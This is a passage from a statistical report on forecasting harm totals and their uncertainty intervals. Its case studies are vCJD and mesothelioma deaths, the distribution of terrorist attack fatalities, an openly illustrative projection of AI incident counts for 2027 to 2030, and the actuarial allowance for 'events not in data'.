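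4. Forecast deaths for each set of values, allow for Poisson scatter and read off the percentiles.

The interval for 2009 extended 83 deaths either side of the forecast. Poisson scatter alone would give about 72, so parameter uncertainty added little at first.

The intervals were still too narrow. HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain 2020* (2020) gives an average of 2,140 male deaths a year for 2013 to 2017. The upper limits for those five years average 2,136, so deaths must have exceeded the limit in at least one year.

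The forecasts of male mesothelioma deaths for 2012 to 2020 total 18,187, but about 18,960 men died of the disease. If the errors had been independent from year to year, the 90% interval for the total would have been about 17,850 to 18,520, well below the recorded total. If all the parameter error had been the same in every year, the interval would have reached about 18,970, only just wide enough to include the recorded total. These are rough calculations from the published yearly limits.

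The intervals did not include the largest uncertainty, which was the level of exposure after 1978. Mesothelioma takes so long to appear that deaths up to 2006 provided almost no information about it. Tan and colleagues assumed that exposure fell steadily after 1978, to 4% of its peak by 2000, 2% by 2010 and 0.75% by 2050. If exposure had stayed at its 1978 level, deaths to 2050 would exceed the model's upper limit. The long-run interval is therefore conditional on the assumed decline, although readers could easily take it as unconditional.

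Evidence from outside the death records has since made the assumption more plausible. HSE cites a study that measured asbestos fibres in people's lungs and found that the amounts kept falling in generations too young to have had many mesothelioma deaths.

### Why only one toll was predictable

For both diseases, models that fitted past deaths equally well gave different forecasts. In 2005 Hodgson and colleagues could not tell whether the lungs gradually clear asbestos. They projected a peak of 1,846 mesothelioma deaths among men under 90 if the lungs do not clear it and 1,983 if they do, a difference of 7%. For vCJD, forecasts from models that fitted equally well differed by a factor of at least 100.

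Differences in the data explain most of this gap:

| | vCJD in 2000 | Mesothelioma in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on record | 56 by the end of 1999 | About 30,000 men |
| Years of recorded deaths | 5 | 39 |
| Typical delay | About 12 years, but unknown at the time | 30 years or more |
| Were death rates already falling in any group? | No | Yes, among younger men |
| Other evidence about the delay | Other prion diseases | Studies of asbestos workers |

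The mesothelioma record was longer than the typical delay, so data from older generations already showed how risk rises over several decades. The vCJD modellers had to guess the rest of the curve because their record was less than half as long as the typical delay.

*Simple benchmark for mesothelioma projection for Great Britain* (2016) used only age and year of birth, as the failed 1995 forecast had, and projected a peak of about 2,100 male deaths around 2017. Its model performed slightly better than an exposure-based model when both were tested on data not used to fit them. By 2016 deaths were close to their peak, so the simple method had to extrapolate far less than the 1995 forecast did.

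For a new hazard, a forecaster should first compare the length of the record with the likely delay between exposure and death. If the delay could be longer than the record, an interval from resampled deaths will reflect only the fast cases. An independent count of the people exposed would help because it limits how many slow cases there can be. A similar hazard with a known delay would also help, as would a fall in harm among the people exposed first.

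Many recorded AI incidents, such as car collisions and deepfake frauds, do their harm within days or months. For these incidents, a few years of data already cover the delay between exposure and harm, and the main problem is forecasting future exposure. That is harder for AI than for either disease, because asbestos use and the sale of infected beef had largely stopped when the forecasts began, while AI use is still growing.

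Other AI harms could be slow to appear. If AI-written software contains hidden flaws that attackers find only years later, this year's incidents might be a tiny share of the eventual total or nearly all of it. A forecaster could give a separate interval for each plausible delay and update the intervals every year. For vCJD, two more years of data on deaths narrowed the range more than any analysis of the first 56 deaths could have.

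## Terrorist attacks: where the bootstrap fails

vCJD and mesothelioma kill people one at a time, so a forecaster of either death toll only has to count cases. A terrorist attack can kill nobody or thousands. Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues (2014), in *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*, found that attacks with 21 or more deaths were only 3.5% of all attacks but accounted for half of the people killed. The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for such heavy-tailed harms, and collecting more data may not fix it.

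Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard tried to avoid this problem by fitting a curve to the sizes of the larger attacks. They estimated that an attack as deadly as 9/11 had an 11% to 35% chance of happening somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007. Their estimate depends heavily on where the fitted curve starts. In a later simulation of the method, intervals meant to contain the true chance 90% of the time did so only 64% of the time in one of six set-ups and 71% in another.

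### Events larger than any on record

A resample can never include an event larger than the largest on record, and often it leaves that one out too. In a record of n events, the chance that n random draws include the largest at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ,

which is about 63% for any large n.

The 9/11 attacks killed 2,749 people in New York. In resamples of a record that includes them, the attacks would add nothing to the death toll 37% of the time, 2,749 deaths another 37%, 5,498 deaths 18%, and 8,247 or more 8%. Much of the spread in the resampled totals would therefore come from how many times the computer drew this one event.

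The problem is worse when the record lacks such an event. A ten-year record has about a 90% chance of missing a once-in-a-century event (0.99¹⁰), yet the next ten years have almost a 10% chance of containing one. That is more than the 5% that a 90% interval leaves above its upper limit, so a correct upper limit would have to allow for the event. The bootstrap resamples only recorded events, so about nine times in ten its upper limit could not allow for this one.

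If events are independent and conditions stay the same, the largest event in a twenty-year period is equally likely to fall in either decade. A ten-year forecast based on ten years of data therefore has a 50% chance of including an event larger than any the bootstrap can draw, and a five-year forecast from the same data has a 33% chance. This hardly matters for something like human height, where a new record is only slightly above the old one, but with a heavy tail the new record can be several times as large.

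### Power laws

The usual model for a heavy tail is a power law. Above some threshold x_min, the probability density of an event of size x is proportional to x^−α, which makes the chance that an event reaches size x

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1).

For attacks with at least 10 deaths, Clauset and Woodard use α = 2.4. Attacks with at least 100 deaths are then about 25 times rarer than attacks with at least 10 (10^1.4 ≈ 25), and attacks with at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again. Under a normal distribution, each further tenfold increase in deaths would reduce the frequency by a much larger factor than the one before.

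The exponent α also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. The mean is the sum of each value x multiplied by its probability, and for a power law this sum is finite only if α is above 2. The variance depends on x², so it is finite only if α is above 3.

| Exponent α | Mean | Variance | Attacks with a fitted exponent in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | Infinite | Infinite | International attacks only (1.93) |
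| Above 2, up to 3 | Finite | Infinite | All deadly attacks in the RAND data (2.4) or the Global Terrorism Database (2.91) |
| Above 3 | Finite | Finite | |

(Clauset and Woodard put the limit for infinite variance at 2, but with the exponent defined this way, 2 is the limit for the mean.)

In practice, an infinite mean or variance means that the average or spread of the recorded events doesn't settle down, because occasionally a new event is large enough to shift it. Deaths can't literally have an infinite mean or variance, since no attack can kill more people than are alive. With α = 2.4 and a threshold of 10, the mean is 35 deaths, but the recorded average approaches it slowly. Halving the typical error takes about 11 times as much data, compared with four times for a variable with finite variance.

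### Smaller resamples

For most data, the bootstrap distribution of an average gets closer to the right one as the sample grows. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that this fails when the data come from a distribution with power-law tails heavy enough to make the variance infinite. However large the sample, the bootstrap distribution still depends on which events happened to be in it. Two forecasters with separate records of a million events from the same source could get noticeably different intervals, with no reason to trust either one.

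In *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, Hall (1990) traced the problem to a few extreme values, which determine how the bootstrap distribution behaves. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proved that even a very mild form of the bootstrap needs finite variance to work with probability one.

One remedy is to draw fewer events in each resample than the record contains. According to Miguel Arcones, Athreya considered it in the same 1987 work. If the record has 10,000 events and each resample has 100, the largest event appears in only 1% of resamples. A resample then leaves out the record's largest events much as the record leaves out the largest that could happen, so the resample averages vary in roughly the right way.

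One drawback of this is that the forecaster has to choose the size of the resamples, then convert the spread of averages over 100 events into a spread for 10,000. With finite variance, the spread would shrink by a factor of 10. With α = 2.4, it shrinks by a factor of only about 3.7, so the conversion requires an estimate of the exponent. Another drawback, which Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013) note in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, is that methods based on subsampling give much wider intervals than the ordinary bootstrap.

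Smaller resamples can give a better interval for an average, but they still can't simulate a future attack larger than any so far.

### Refitting the tail

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, used a RAND database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They wanted to know whether 9/11 was a freak event or the kind of event that the rest of the record would lead one to expect. They bootstrapped the fit of the tail instead of the death toll:

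1. Remove 9/11. The largest remaining attack is the 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.
2. Draw an artificial record of the same length at random, with replacement.
3. Fit a power law above each possible threshold. Keep the threshold where the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) is smallest.
4. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in the tail kills 2,749 people or more:

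ρ = 1 − F^(n_tail + 1),

where n_tail is the number of attacks above the threshold, F is the fitted chance that one of them kills fewer than 2,749 people, and the extra one stands for the attack removed in step 1.

5. Repeat 10,000 times. The average of ρ is the estimate, and its 5th and 95th percentiles are the limits of a 90% interval.

Athreya's result doesn't rule this out, because step 3 doesn't average the deaths. For continuous data, the estimate of the exponent is

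α = 1 + n_tail / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min),

and the logarithm of a power-law variable has finite variance. The fitted curve also continues past 500 deaths, so the method can give a probability to attacks larger than any left in the data.

For a single fit with a threshold of 10, the tail has 994 attacks. If α is 2.4, each has a chance of (2,749 / 10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600, of being at least as deadly as 9/11. The chance that at least one of the 994 is that deadly is then 32%. It would be 49% if α were 2.3 and 20% if α were 2.5.

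Clauset and Woodard also tried two other heavy-tailed curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, which eventually fall faster than any power law. Statistical tests did not show which of the three fitted best.

| Tail model | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold estimated | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
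| Stretched exponential, threshold fixed at 10 | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal, threshold fixed at 10 | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The headline range of 11% to 35% therefore covers only the central estimates, and their intervals together run from 6% to 67%. Estimating the threshold widens the interval because the estimated threshold is 4 or 5 deaths in about 15% of the resamples, and those fits have a heavier tail, with an average exponent of 2.21. Clauset and Woodard did not average the models because, they argued, averaging can hide the uncertainty about the shape of the tail.

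The ratio of the two largest death tolls gives a quick check that requires no bootstrap or count of attacks. In a power law, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the second largest is r^−(α − 1). The New York death toll was about 5.5 times that of Sinjar. With α = 2.4, the probability of a ratio at least that large is about 9%, which is low but not extremely low.

Clauset and Woodard would have called 9/11 statistically unlikely only if its estimated chance were negligible, say below 1%. None of their variations gave an estimate that low, so they describe their conclusion that it was not unlikely as highly robust. But a forecaster of harm needs the probability itself, and their estimates of it varied greatly. The estimate was 53% with the Global Terrorism Database, a larger collection kept at the University of Maryland, and 56% when they fitted a separate tail to each type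 of weapon. For the same set of attacks in economically developed countries, it was 3% when their method set the threshold and 22% when they fixed it at 10 deaths.

### Where does the tail begin?

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published the study with comments from other statisticians, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*. Several of the statisticians thought a threshold of about 10 deaths was too low.

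Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes that includes the power law as a special case. The chance that an attack above the threshold μ kills more than y people is

(1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A larger ξ means a heavier tail, and α = 2.4 corresponds to ξ = 0.71. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible attack. Reich and Porter left out 9/11 and tried three thresholds:

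| Threshold | Attacks above it | Shape ξ | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% | 3.1% to 18.3% |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 | 1% | 0 to 7.1% |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 to 0.2% |

A standard diagnostic plot suggested that a threshold of 10 was too low for this model and 100 was high enough. With a threshold of 100, 9/11 was an outlier, contrary to Clauset and Woodard's conclusion. Reich and Porter compare the problem to forecasting rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms are a poor guide to tropical storms. They ask whether 853 attacks are comparable to 9/11.

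The interval of 0 to 0.2% is hard to believe. It comes from 33 attacks, none of which killed many more than 500 people. That is too little evidence for such a narrow interval on an attack five times as large. The fitted values also imply that no attack can kill more than about 3,350 people, a limit that nothing outside the data supports.

If 9/11 did come from a separate process, we can't learn from the smaller attacks how often that process produces an attack. The forecaster then has only one event in 40 years to work from. Under a Poisson model, a 90% confidence interval for the chance of another such attack within a decade would run from about 1% to 70%.

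Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37% chance of an explosives attack reaching the size of 9/11, higher than for any other type of attack. Mohler (2013) found that the power law fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest explosives attacks poorly. When Mohler fitted a second, steeper power law above 80 deaths, the estimated chance fell to about 4%. The evidence for the second curve was modest (p = 0.07), and Mohler chose the break at 80 deaths by eye.

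The method did not detect the poor fit because it picks the threshold by the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and far out in the tail both are close to 100%, so the gap can't be large. With α = 2.4 and a threshold of 10, only 0.4% of the fitted tail is above 500 deaths. If no attack had killed that many people, the gap there would still be only 0.4 percentage points. Mid-sized attacks therefore largely determine the fit, even though the aim is to predict the largest ones.

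The full record shows a weaker version of the same pattern. The fitted power law implies about 100 attacks with more than 50 deaths, and there were 103, counting 9/11. It implies nearly 40 with more than 100 deaths, but there were 34, and about four with 500 or more, but there were two. The last difference could easily be due to chance, which is the basic difficulty with judging a tail by its largest events.

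### Coverage of 64% and 71%

Clauset and Woodard tested their method on artificial data and found that its estimates were close to the true probability on average, but they did not report how often its intervals contained that probability. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) measured this in another of the published comments. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 events from each of three known distributions, ran Clauset and Woodard's code on each dataset, and counted how often the 90% interval contained the true chance of a 9/11-sized event. They did this first with the threshold set at 10 and again with the code choosing it.

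| Source of the artificial events | Coverage, threshold set at 10 | Coverage, threshold estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Power law only | 89% | 91% |
| Real attacks below 10 deaths, power law above | 64% | 90% |
| Generalised Pareto distribution | 92% | 71% |

Coverage was close to 90% in four of the six set-ups, so the bootstrap can work for heavy-tailed data when it resamples the fit of a suitable model.

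The 71% is the more worrying result for real data, where nobody knows the true distribution. A generalised Pareto distribution resembles a power law only far out in the tail. The code tended to set the threshold too low, so it fitted the power law partly to events too small to follow one. This made the exponents too small and the tails too heavy. The bootstrap repeated the same error in every resample, as it did when Hesterberg fitted a straight line to curved data.

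The 64% is harder to explain. Cui and colleagues suggest that fixing the threshold leaves out the uncertainty about where the tail begins. But the fixed threshold of 10 was correct in this set-up, so there was no such uncertainty.

A mistake at the boundary seems more likely. The stated true chance, 2.44%, implies that 6.4% of the events came from the power law. That matches the share of real attacks with more than 10 deaths, whereas 7.5% had 10 or more. If the simulation kept the real attacks with exactly 10 deaths and the code counted them as part of the tail, about 11 of the 75 events in a typical tail would not have come from the power law. The fitted exponent would then average about 2.6 instead of 2.4, and coverage would fall to roughly two-thirds. Estimating the threshold would fix this by moving the threshold just above 10, and coverage did return to 90% when it was estimated. This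 explanation is an inference from the published figures. If it is right, both failures occurred because the tail did not follow the fitted curve.

The simulated records were also much shorter than the real one, with about 75 events in the tail in the mixed set-up, compared with 994 real attacks. More data would narrow the intervals, but it would not correct a threshold that is too low.

Clauset and Woodard replied to all the comments in a short *Rejoinder* (2013), which does not address the coverage figures directly. They argue that the power law deserves some priority because researchers have proposed mechanisms that would produce it in terrorism, but none for the other curves. They also defend simple models, because raising the threshold leaves fewer attacks to fit and makes a flexible model such as the generalised Pareto more likely to fit chance patterns in the data. They say their way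 of choosing the threshold works well in practice but agree that forecasting needs more research on how to choose it.

The warning about flexible models is persuasive for the fit to 33 attacks, but less so as a response to the simulation, in which the simple model failed. A power law fitted from too low a threshold will give stable, precise estimates that are wrong.

### The forecast for 2012 to 2021

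Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack in the following decade, this time with 9/11 in the data. The number of deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of Iraq and Afghanistan, so they used three scenarios for the yearly number:

| Tail model | Optimistic (400 a year) | Status quo (2,000 a year) | Pessimistic (10,000 a year) |
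|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The chance depends more on the scenario than on the model. Switching from the log-normal to the power law multiplies the chance by about 1.5 to 2.7, while switching from the optimistic scenario to the pessimistic one multiplies it by 8 to 15. The scenarios were not assigned probabilities, but weighting them equally would give a pooled chance of 51% under the power law.

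Mohler tried to replace the scenarios with a forecast of the number of attacks. In Mohler's model, the rate of attacks drifts at random but tends to return to a long-run average. Fitted to attacks with 10 or more deaths from 1980 to 2011, the model put most of the probability on 1,000 to 3,000 such attacks in the following decade. Only the status quo scenario, which implies about 1,650 attacks, falls within that range. The optimistic scenario implies about 330 and the pessimistic one about 8,300.

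No attack as deadly as 9/11 happened between 2012 and 2021. *Hamas's October 7 Attack*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, ranks 9/11 as the deadliest terrorist attack since 1970 and the October 2023 attack on Israel, which killed about 1,200 people, as the third deadliest. In June 2014, Islamic State killed about 1,700 cadets near Camp Speicher in Iraq, well below the 2,749 deaths counted for 9/11.

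Even this simple check depends on definitions. The CSIS ranking leaves out attacks on military targets and massacres in campaigns of ethnic cleansing, such as the Yazidi genocide of 2014. Counter Terror Business, reporting on another index, describes the October 2023 attack as the largest since 9/11, which would put it second. According to US government figures reported by PBS, the deadliest attack between 9/11 and the end of 2014 was on a prison in Mosul and killed 670 people. The sources disagree about the largest events, and a tail model is sensitive to those events.

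Attacks were probably more common than in the status quo scenario. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) reports nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014 and 8,500 in 2019, based on the Global Terrorism Database, which START runs. An earlier University of Maryland summary of the same database implies about 8,500 in 2012. These totals include attacks that killed nobody, which made up half of the attacks in 2013 according to the Global Terrorism Index (cited in Goepner 2014). Halving the totals gives roughly 4,000 to 8,500 deadly attacks a year. The figures aren't strictly comparable with the RAND data, because the Global Terrorism Database uses a broader definition of terrorism.

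With 5,000 deadly attacks a year, the three models would have given a roughly 40% to 80% chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack during the decade. The absence of such an attack counts only slightly against the power law. In the status quo scenario, the power law gave a 54% chance of no such attack and the log-normal gave 81%, so the outcome favours the log-normal by 1.5 to 1. At 5,000 attacks a year, the ratio is still less than 3 to 1. Choosing between the two models would take several more decades like this one.

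### Adding a tail to a harm total

A forecaster who wants to predict total deaths, not just the chance of one huge attack, can add a fitted tail to the ordinary bootstrap. Each repeat refits the tail to a resample and draws the number of future events. It then draws the sizes of the smaller events from the record and the sizes of the larger ones from the fitted tail, and adds them up.

The advantage is that the total includes events larger than any on record. With α = 2.4 and a threshold of 10, attacks deadlier than Sinjar account for 21% of the expected deaths in the tail, and attacks deadlier than 9/11 account for 11%. If α were 2.1, the share for attacks deadlier than 9/11 would be 57%. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) finds an even larger gap between modelled and recorded deaths for wars. Its tail model, which allows for an upper limit on casualties, gives an average death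 toll at least three times the average of the recorded conflicts.

But the forecaster has to assume that the power law continues far beyond the data. Mohler calculates that with α = 2.4, the deadliest attack in a record of this length would have a 5% chance of killing more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance of killing more than 37,000. Mohler doubts that knives or guns could kill that many people. If they can't, the power law must stop somewhere for those weapons, but the recorded attacks don't show where.

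Clauset and Woodard's method also treats attacks as independent draws from a distribution that never changes, which they accept can't be strictly true. Another of the published comments points out that this assumption conflicts with the obvious changes over time in their own chart of attacks. Martens and colleagues found that terrorist groups attacked more often, and killed more people per attack, in the run-up to their deadliest attacks.

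Large attacks also cluster in particular years. PBS reports two attacks with more than 100 deaths in 2013 and 20 in 2014. If such attacks were independent and equally likely in both years, a split that uneven would have a probability of about 1 in 8,000. A forecaster who assumes independence and a constant rate will get too narrow an interval for a total, even with the right tail for deaths per attack. More recent models try to relax these assumptions. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) models extremes under changing conditions, allowing one event to make others more likely soon afterwards, and applies the model to daily terrorism deaths from 1968 to 2009.

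For AI harms, a forecaster can't fit a tail to the existing severity ratings because they are only ranks. A forecaster who collected dollar losses instead could fit one, but a small sample would leave its exponent uncertain. The standard error of the exponent is about (α − 1)/√n_tail, where α is the exponent and n_tail is the number of incidents above the threshold. With 30 such incidents and a true exponent of 2.4, the 90% interval for the estimate would run from about 2.0, where the expected total is infinite, to about 2.8.

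The forecaster should therefore report percentiles of the simulated totals instead of their mean, which a few enormous draws can dominate when the exponent α is close to 2. Showing how the upper limit changes with α would also help, because it will take a long time to collect enough data to estimate α precisely. Narrowing its interval to 2.3–2.5 would take about 530 incidents above the threshold, even if the power law were the right model.

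## A worked projection of AI incidents from 2027 to 2030

This small example combines the methods from insurance and demography to project how many incidents dated 2027 to 2030 the AI Incident Database will record. The scenarios, weights and spreads are invented, so the results illustrate how the method works and are not a forecast.

| Scenario | Weight | Median total | Yearly growth that would give this total | 90% interval if the scenario occurs |
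|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 0.3 | 1,800 | 6% | 1,190 to 2,720 |
| Growth continues | 0.5 | 4,800 | 38% | 3,180 to 7,240 |
| Surge | 0.2 | 12,000 | 74% | 7,950 to 18,100 |

The growth rates start from the AI Index's count of 362 incidents for 2025. The middle median is close to 4,755, the sum of the hackathon team's yearly medians.

Within each scenario, the total follows a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the log scale, which covers both parameter and process uncertainty. Since e^(1.645 × 0.25) = 1.51, each 90% interval runs from the median divided by 1.51 to the median multiplied by 1.51. The 0.25 is a guess, but it falls between the value implied by the hackathon team's interval for 2030 (about 0.21) and the value implied by the wider interval of roughly 1,200 to 3,100 that the team's back-test errors suggest (about 0.29).

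### One scenario or all three

A forecaster who published only the middle scenario would report a 90% interval of 3,180 to 7,240. If the weights are right, that interval has only a 46% chance of containing the total, because the other two scenarios have a combined probability of 50%.

Drawing totals from all three scenarios in proportion to their weights gives a pooled interval of about 1,410 to 14,200, three times as wide as the middle scenario's.

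We can check these limits by hand because the scenarios barely overlap. The surge has a probability of 20% and produces nearly every total above 14,200, so the top 5% of all totals is the top quarter of the surge totals. The 75th percentile of the surge is 12,000 × e^(0.674 × 0.25), or 14,200. Likewise, the bottom 5% of all totals is the bottom sixth of the levelling-off totals, and the highest total in that sixth is about 1,410.

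The variance within the scenarios averages 2.8 million, and the variance between their means is 13.6 million, or 83% of the total. Refining the statistics within each scenario therefore has little effect on the pooled interval. Raising the log standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.5 would more than double the width of the middle scenario's interval but widen the pooled interval by only about a quarter, to 1,100–17,200.

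The example also shows a weakness of using only a few scenarios. If recorded incidents kept growing by about 55% a year, as they did in 2024 and 2025, the total for 2027 to 2030 would be about 7,550, which falls between the middle scenario's interval and the surge scenario's. The pooled interval includes that total, but the pooled distribution gives only a 2% probability to totals between 7,240 and 7,950. A forecaster who noticed this gap should add a fourth scenario or widen the existing ones.

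### How much the weights matter

The table shows the effect of moving weight between the surge and middle scenarios. The levelling-off scenario keeps its weight of 0.3, so the lower limit stays at 1,410.

| Weight on the surge | Weight on continued growth | Upper limit of the pooled interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 15,300 | 6,250 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 14,200 | 5,510 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 12,000 | 4,770 |
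| 0.05 | 0.65 | 8,760 | 4,400 |
| 0.04 | 0.66 | 8,080 | 4,320 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 6,920 | 4,020 |

The upper limit falls by about a fifth when the surge scenario's weight drops from 0.3 to 0.1. It falls by a third when the weight drops from 0.1 to 0.04, because the surge's probability is then below the 5% cut-off. At 0.04, the interval excludes almost all of the surge scenario, including its median, yet few people could confidently say whether a surge has a 4% or a 10% chance.

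The lower limit is just as sensitive to the weight on levelling off. If that weight fell from 0.3 to 0.04 and the difference went to continued growth, the lower limit would rise from 1,410 to about 2,800.

Forecasters disagree about whether AI progress will speed up, continue or stall, and the evidence on incidents is just as divided. The next table applies several growth rates to the 362 incidents of 2025, except in the hackathon row, which adds up the team's own forecasts.

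| Source of the growth rate | Yearly growth | Total for 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Range the Good Judgment crowd thought most likely | 2% to 30% | 1,550 to 3,790 |
| The hackathon team's medians | 43% to 45% | 4,755 |
| Recorded incidents in 2024 and 2025 | 55% | 7,550 |
| AI-related lawsuits, 2021 to 2025 | 81% | 14,300 |

The lawsuit figure comes from a Gallagher study that found a 978% increase over the four years, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the crowd was forecasting four months of healthcare events in a different database and the lawsuit row counts lawsuits rather than incidents. But each row is a plausible starting point for choosing weights, and together they span all three scenarios.

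Suppose two forecasters agree about what would happen in each scenario but disagree about how likely each scenario is. The first finds the crowd persuasive and gives levelling off, continued growth and a surge weights of 0.8, 0.18 and 0.02, which produce a pooled interval of about 1,230 to 6,110. The second trusts recent trends and chooses weights of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.4, which produce an interval of about 2,590 to 16,000.

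### A million people harmed

The projection so far counts incidents. To project total harm, we assume that each incident harms one person and add a separate event that harms a million people. This event can happen at most once, with a 1% chance each year until it does.

The event has a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of happening within the four years. That is less than the 5% of outcomes above the interval's upper limit, so the event stays outside the interval. The upper limit of the pooled interval rises only from 14,200 to about 17,900.

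The mean rises far more, to about 44,900 people. Ordinary incidents contribute 5,510 and the rare event contributes about 39,400 (0.0394 × 1,000,000). The total will probably fall within the 90% interval of 1,400 to 17,900, but the mean is two and a half times the upper limit because 88% of the expected harm comes from an event that is unlikely to happen.

A small change in the assumed chance can make the interval look completely different:

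| Yearly chance of the event | Chance over four years | Upper limit | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14,200 | 5,510 |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 15,500 | 25,400 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 17,900 | 44,900 |
| 1.2% | 4.7% | 20,600 | 52,700 |
| 1.3% | 5.1% | just over 1,000,000 | 56,500 |

Raising the yearly chance of such an event from 1.2% to 1.3% increases the mean by 7% and the upper limit almost fiftyfold. No data could distinguish between those two chances, since even rejecting a yearly chance of 1.3% at the 95% level would take about 230 years of records without such an event.

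The average of the worst 5% of outcomes avoids this sudden jump. It is about 16,600 people without the event and about 797,000 with it, though the second figure still depends on the assumed 1%.

### Events not in data

Actuaries have had to deal with this problem formally since the European Union drew up Solvency II, its rules for how much money insurers must hold. The rules define the best estimate of future claims as a probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes. Insurers had previously tended to average only the reasonably foreseeable ones. In the worked example, the average is 5,510 for the reasonably foreseeable outcomes and 44,900 for all possible outcomes.

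Actuaries call the missing part "events not in data" (ENID), formerly "binary events". Britain's insurance regulator, the PRA, prefers the newer name because an event missing from the data need not be extreme or rare. It also warns that projecting from historical data alone is unlikely to satisfy the rules.

*Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers* (Dreksler, Allen and colleagues, 2015), written on behalf of a working party of UK actuaries, describes the methods and the arguments about them. It defines the allowance as the amount that must be added to an existing best estimate so that it covers all possible outcomes. The allowance can be negative, for instance if a court might rule in insurers' favour. Most discussion is about bad surprises, though. The 2011 guidance from the Lloyd's of London insurance market lists possible ones, including nanotechnology, genetically modified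 crops and meteor strikes, and gives asbestos as a past example.

Lloyd's suggested three practical ways to calculate the allowance, and Dreksler and colleagues reproduce its own criticisms of each:

- **Use history.** Count the unforeseen kinds of claim over the past 30 or 40 years and work out how much each added to reserves. This is simple, but past surprises may be a poor guide to future ones.
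- **List current threats.** Give each one a probability and a cost, and add up the products. Lloyd's thought it "almost impossible" to find realistic numbers, and no list can include everything.
- **Extend the tail.** Fit a distribution, assume that the existing estimate leaves out the worst outcomes, such as those beyond the 1-in-200 level, and raise the estimate to the mean of the full distribution. The answer is very sensitive to the chosen distribution and to the share assumed missing.

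The million-person event in the worked example is a one-item list of threats. Its cost is known only because it was invented.

Lloyd's encouraged insurers to extend the tail of their loss distributions. For the pooled projection without the million-person event, leaving out the top 0.5% of totals lowers the mean from 5,510 to about 5,430, so correcting for the omission raises it by 1.5%. Including the million-person event requires multiplying the mean by eight, and a tail fitted to ordinary incidents does not indicate that a correction this large is needed.

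The choice of distribution matters even without a special event. For a single lognormal distribution, leaving out the top 0.5% requires these corrections:

| Standard deviation on the log scale | Increase needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 39% |

Dreksler and colleagues found no consensus on method. Some insurers added a percentage based on expert judgement, and others added nothing because they thought their assumptions already allowed for such events. The working party also knew of no reliable benchmarks, and Lloyd's said the figures in its own guidance should not be used as benchmarks.

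Comparing insurers' allowances can mislead because insurers start from different estimates. If one actuary's estimate already includes a pending court case and another's doesn't, the second actuary needs a larger allowance for the same risk. Similarly, an AI forecaster whose surge scenario already includes a widespread failure of one model should not add that failure again as a separate event.

After the working party reported, Kirk and Krvavych (2016) continued the debate with *‘ENID Loading: we finally cracked it’*, which offered an approximation that does not assume a particular distribution. Removing that assumption would help, but it's hard to see how any formula could give the probability of an event that has never happened.

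### Stress scenarios and margins

A forecaster who can't justify a probability for a bad event can still describe the event and calculate its effects. Actuaries call this a stress scenario. In a reverse stress test, they start with an outcome that would ruin the insurer and work out what could cause it.

Dreksler and colleagues recommend that underwriters, claims managers and actuaries meet to think of possible events and keep minutes as evidence for their assumptions. They accept that nobody can identify every future outcome, but argue that the meetings are still worthwhile because people from different disciplines challenge each other's assumptions about which risks are likely.

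A hypothetical reverse stress test for AI might start from a million people harmed. That could happen if 200 hospital groups used the same faulty triage model and it affected 5,000 patients at each. Planners can then find out how many hospitals share a model and how quickly staff would notice a fault, without first agreeing on whether the yearly chance of such an event is 1% or 0.1%. But readers may mistake the chosen scenario for the worst case, when there could be worse ones that nobody thought of.

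Margins for systemic risk widen an interval to allow for ordinary shifts in conditions. Actuaries can base the margin on past errors where back-tests exist, as with the 19% factor for homeowners insurance. Otherwise they rely on judgement. Dreksler and colleagues note that managers often adjust the actuary's estimate, and that these adjustments tend to be cautious and to leave out possible good news. Under Solvency II, insurers remove such prudence from the best estimate unless it relates to specific events.

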